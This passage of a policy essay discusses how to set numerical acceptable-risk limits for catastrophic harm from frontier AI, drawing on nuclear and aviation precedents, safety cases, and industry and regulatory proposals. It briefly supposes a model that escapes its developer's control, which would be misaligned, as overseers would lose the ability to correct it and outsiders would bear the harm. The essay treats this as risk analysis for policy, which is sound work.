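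Such forecasts cover every developer, so they cannot be compared directly with a limit on one release. If a 2% risk by 2050 came equally from 200 major releases, each would contribute about 0.01%. A limit of 0.1% per release would let all of them through. If every release were right at that limit and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

1 − 0.999^200 ≈ 18%.

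A limit on the risk from each release therefore needs a limit on the total risk as well. If the total limit is strict, the forecasters' disagreement may not matter much. For example, if society would accept no more than a 0.1% chance of extinction by 2100, the estimates of both groups in the tournament would exceed the limit.

### Tightening the limit as the harm grows

The simplest way to scale a limit is to hold the expected number of deaths constant. Britain's nuclear regulator expects the chance of an accident that kills 100 or more people to be no higher than 1 in 100,000 a year at a new plant. For exactly 100 deaths, that is an expected loss of 0.001 deaths a year. A catastrophe that killed a billion people would be ten million times larger, so its limit would be

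10⁻⁵ ÷ 10⁷ = 10⁻¹²,

or one in a trillion a year.

Some nuclear rules are stricter than this for large accidents. Extending them to a billion deaths gives much lower limits.

| How the limit falls as deaths rise | Yearly limit for a billion deaths |
|---|---|
| In proportion to deaths | 1 × 10⁻¹² |
| At the slope of Farmer's 1967 line (−1.5) | 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| At the slope of the Dutch rule (−2) | 1 × 10⁻¹⁹ |

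None of these figures gives extra weight to irreversible harm. A society that loses a billion people might recover, but extinction would also prevent all future lives. If society counted an irreversible loss as 100 times worse than a recoverable one with the same number of deaths, the one-in-a-trillion limit would fall to one in 100 trillion.

No developer could show that it met any of these limits. If there is a one-in-a-million chance that a developer's safety argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, that alone adds a risk of one in a billion a year, which is 1,000 times the loosest limit in the table. Enforcing such a limit would either amount to a ban or reward the developers most willing to make up low risk estimates.

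The limit would be very different if it were based on the risks people already face. The NRC set its health objectives at 0.1% of such risks. If the yearly chance of a billion deaths from war, disease and other existing causes were 1 in 1,000, the same approach would allow AI to add 1 in a million, which is a million times looser than 1 in a trillion. Existing rules also vary by country and industry. In a review cited by Koessler and colleagues, the acceptable frequency of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year. A limit can be calculated only after a principle has been chosen, and the choice has to be justified on other grounds.

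### Would a number mislead?

Critics of numerical limits worry about false precision. An estimate of 0.02% looks like a measurement even if it came from a few experts' guesses, and a company could use it to present a dangerous release as proven safe. The 1975 Reactor Safety Study gave a similar false impression of certainty, although it was based on better evidence than AI developers have.

But describing a risk as "low" does not make the estimate behind it any more certain, and it makes disagreements harder to see. If one expert expects 50 groups to attempt an attack and another expects 500, they can argue about the evidence for each figure. Errors are also easier to detect in numerical predictions. Murray and colleagues point out that if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and no rise follows, its developers know they need to revise it. Publishing ranges and the reasoning behind them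 is a better response to the danger of false precision than publishing only words.

*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* argues that AI companies should publish numerical risk estimates because honest ones would probably be alarming. Collman, Rogero and Brewer wrote the essay for a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns about advanced AI, though the series represents only the views of its named authors. They reviewed five companies' frameworks from March 2025 or earlier and found that none included a method for estimating the probability of disaster. The frameworks listed foreseeable dangers and ways to guard against them, but did not estimate the total risk, which would include dangers nobody had thought of.

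Anthropic's framework left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because the company did not yet understand the danger well enough. Collman and colleagues argue that a company should still count a poorly understood danger and make its estimate more uncertain. They suspect that companies avoid adding up the total risk because an honest total would be unacceptable even after counting the benefits.

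Their demand for an estimate of the total is reasonable, and Anthropic's later risk reports still don't provide one, since they rate the main threats in words. Their prediction that the total would be unacceptable is harder to assess because it depends heavily on their view that building superintelligence with today's understanding would most likely end in disaster. Someone who doubts that view can still agree that a company claiming its risk is acceptable should have to show its estimate.

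### Safety cases as an alternative

Engineers in established industries often argue for safety without relying on one overall number. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) explain in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions made throughout its design, and that test flights without a crash are only part of the evidence. A good safety case records those decisions from the start of development until the system is retired. A safety case for an AI model would cover what data the company left out of training, why it chose a particular design, and how the finished model behaved in tests.

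A safety case could prevent problems that a risk estimate would only measure. It also gives reviewers specific claims to challenge. A clear safety case should reveal, for example, that safety depends entirely on one monitoring program, which an estimate of 1 in 10,000 may not show.

However, Feakins and colleagues find that safety cases for frontier AI have mostly departed from this tradition. Many are made after a model is finished and mainly show that testers found nothing dangerous. One proposed case cited evidence for the claim that a system posed no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, without explaining why the evidence supported it. A badly done safety case becomes what engineers call "paper safety", a document used to approve a decision already made.

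Safety cases also don't remove the need for a limit. In the engineering tradition, the risk assessment behind a safety case includes setting an acceptable level of risk. Without one, a reviewer has no standard for what "safe enough" means. Jackson and colleagues see safety cases and risk models as complementary, with the models supplying estimates that a safety case uses as evidence. That seems the better arrangement, since reviewers can see both where an estimate comes from and how much risk remains.

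### Rivals and the cost of delay

A company can argue that it should be held responsible only for the risk its own model adds. If attackers can switch to a rival's model, a limit on total risk would penalize a careful company for its competitors' carelessness. Koessler and colleagues agree that for existing dangers, such as cyberattacks, a limit should usually apply to the increase in risk that AI causes. They would measure that increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in heart attack deaths means far more deaths than a 5% rise in shark deaths. But they warn that if the baseline includes rivals' expected models, each company could behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

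The argument is much weaker for a model that might escape its developer's control, because a second such model from a rival adds to the danger from the first instead of replacing it.

A regulator could set one limit on the chance of catastrophe for the whole industry and divide it among developers. Aviation regulators did something similar when they split the allowed rate of catastrophic system failures among 100 failure conditions. If the total limit were 1 in 10,000 a year and there were ten developers, each could be allowed 1 in 100,000. No company could then get a larger allowance by citing the risks its rivals take. But the regulator would have to decide how to divide the limit and what to do when an eleventh developer entered the industry.

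The benefits lost to delay should also count. About 60 million people die each year. If a new model's medical discoveries would prevent 1% of those deaths, holding it back for a year would cost 600,000 lives. Set against a catastrophe that would kill a billion people, the delay saves lives on average only if it lowers the chance of that catastrophe by more than

600,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000 = 0.06 percentage points.

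On these figures, a one-in-a-trillion limit would be far too strict, because it could require a long delay to remove a tiny risk. But the same calculation supports waiting a year if that would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 0.5% to 0.4%. The 1% benefit is as much a guess as the risk, and a company selling the model has reasons to overestimate the benefit. Some of the benefit might come from weaker models or from releasing the new one only to medical researchers. The comparison also treats a billion deaths as exactly a billion times as bad as one, which is inconsistent with most of the stricter rules for large accidents.

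### Who may set the limit

Astronauts and patients can usually learn the risks and refuse them, but people cannot opt out of a pandemic that a stranger started with an AI model's help. Most of them have no relationship with the company that made the model. Starr's reasoning about voluntary and imposed risks implies that they should get the stricter standard. A company cannot obtain consent from billions of people, so the practical question is who may decide on their behalf.

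Koessler and colleagues think regulators have more legitimacy and better incentives than companies, because much of the harm from a disaster would fall on outsiders. A company's owners and staff, meanwhile, gain from a release. Public rule-making also opens the decision to scrutiny. The NRC spent years revising and testing its safety goals, and anyone who objected knew which figure to dispute. Anthropic, by contrast, replaced its commitment to keep risks below acceptable levels in a single revision of its own policy.

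However, companies know their models best and can change a rule within weeks, while a regulator may take years and still depend on the companies for evidence. A public body could define the harm and set the limit, the developer could submit its estimate, and an independent evaluator could check it. The people who profit from the risk would then not decide how much of it is acceptable, and officials would not need to understand every model.

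Even a national limit would leave most of the affected people without a say. An American regulator answers to Americans, but a model made in California could help someone cause a disaster in India. Koessler and colleagues think a limit may have to count harm anywhere in the world. That would protect foreigners, but only an agreement between governments could begin to give them a say.

### The proposals of late 2026

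The industry's recent proposals would give governments and outside evaluators more power. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, Amodei called for laws requiring frontier developers to assess their risks, accept outside testing and host evaluators inside the company. The government could block training it judged too risky, and developers would wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. OpenAI's Sam Altman had backed Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown, and OpenAI has since introduced safety cases and additional internal reviews.

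A waiting period would slow development and give evaluators time to find problems, but it would not set a limit on the chance of catastrophe. Someone would still have to decide how much risk justified blocking a model. A power to block training would be easier to defend in court, and harder to abuse, if the law stated what harm it was meant to prevent and how likely that harm had to be.

According to Axios, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies shape rules to protect themselves from competition. The concern is reasonable, because large companies can most easily afford evaluators and lengthy assessments. Numerical risk models add to the burden. Murray and colleagues report that building one can take experts with rare skills up to a month of part-time work. Exempting developers whose models are well behind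 the frontier would reduce the problem.

Other critics do not trust Anthropic to slow down. More than 1,000 people signed a November statement, organized by the Center for AI Safety, that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about. If they are right, their criticism supports binding outside rules, which Amodei's plan would create.

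Any such law would need a way to identify the models it covers. The usual method is to count the computing operations used in training. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's Jared Kaplan wrote that most Claude models released in 2026 had used fewer, including some that advanced the frontier. A law with the same cutoff would have missed them. Koessler and colleagues had recommended using this count only as a first filter because it is a poor guide to risk, and Kaplan's figures suggest that it may no longer work well even as a first filter.
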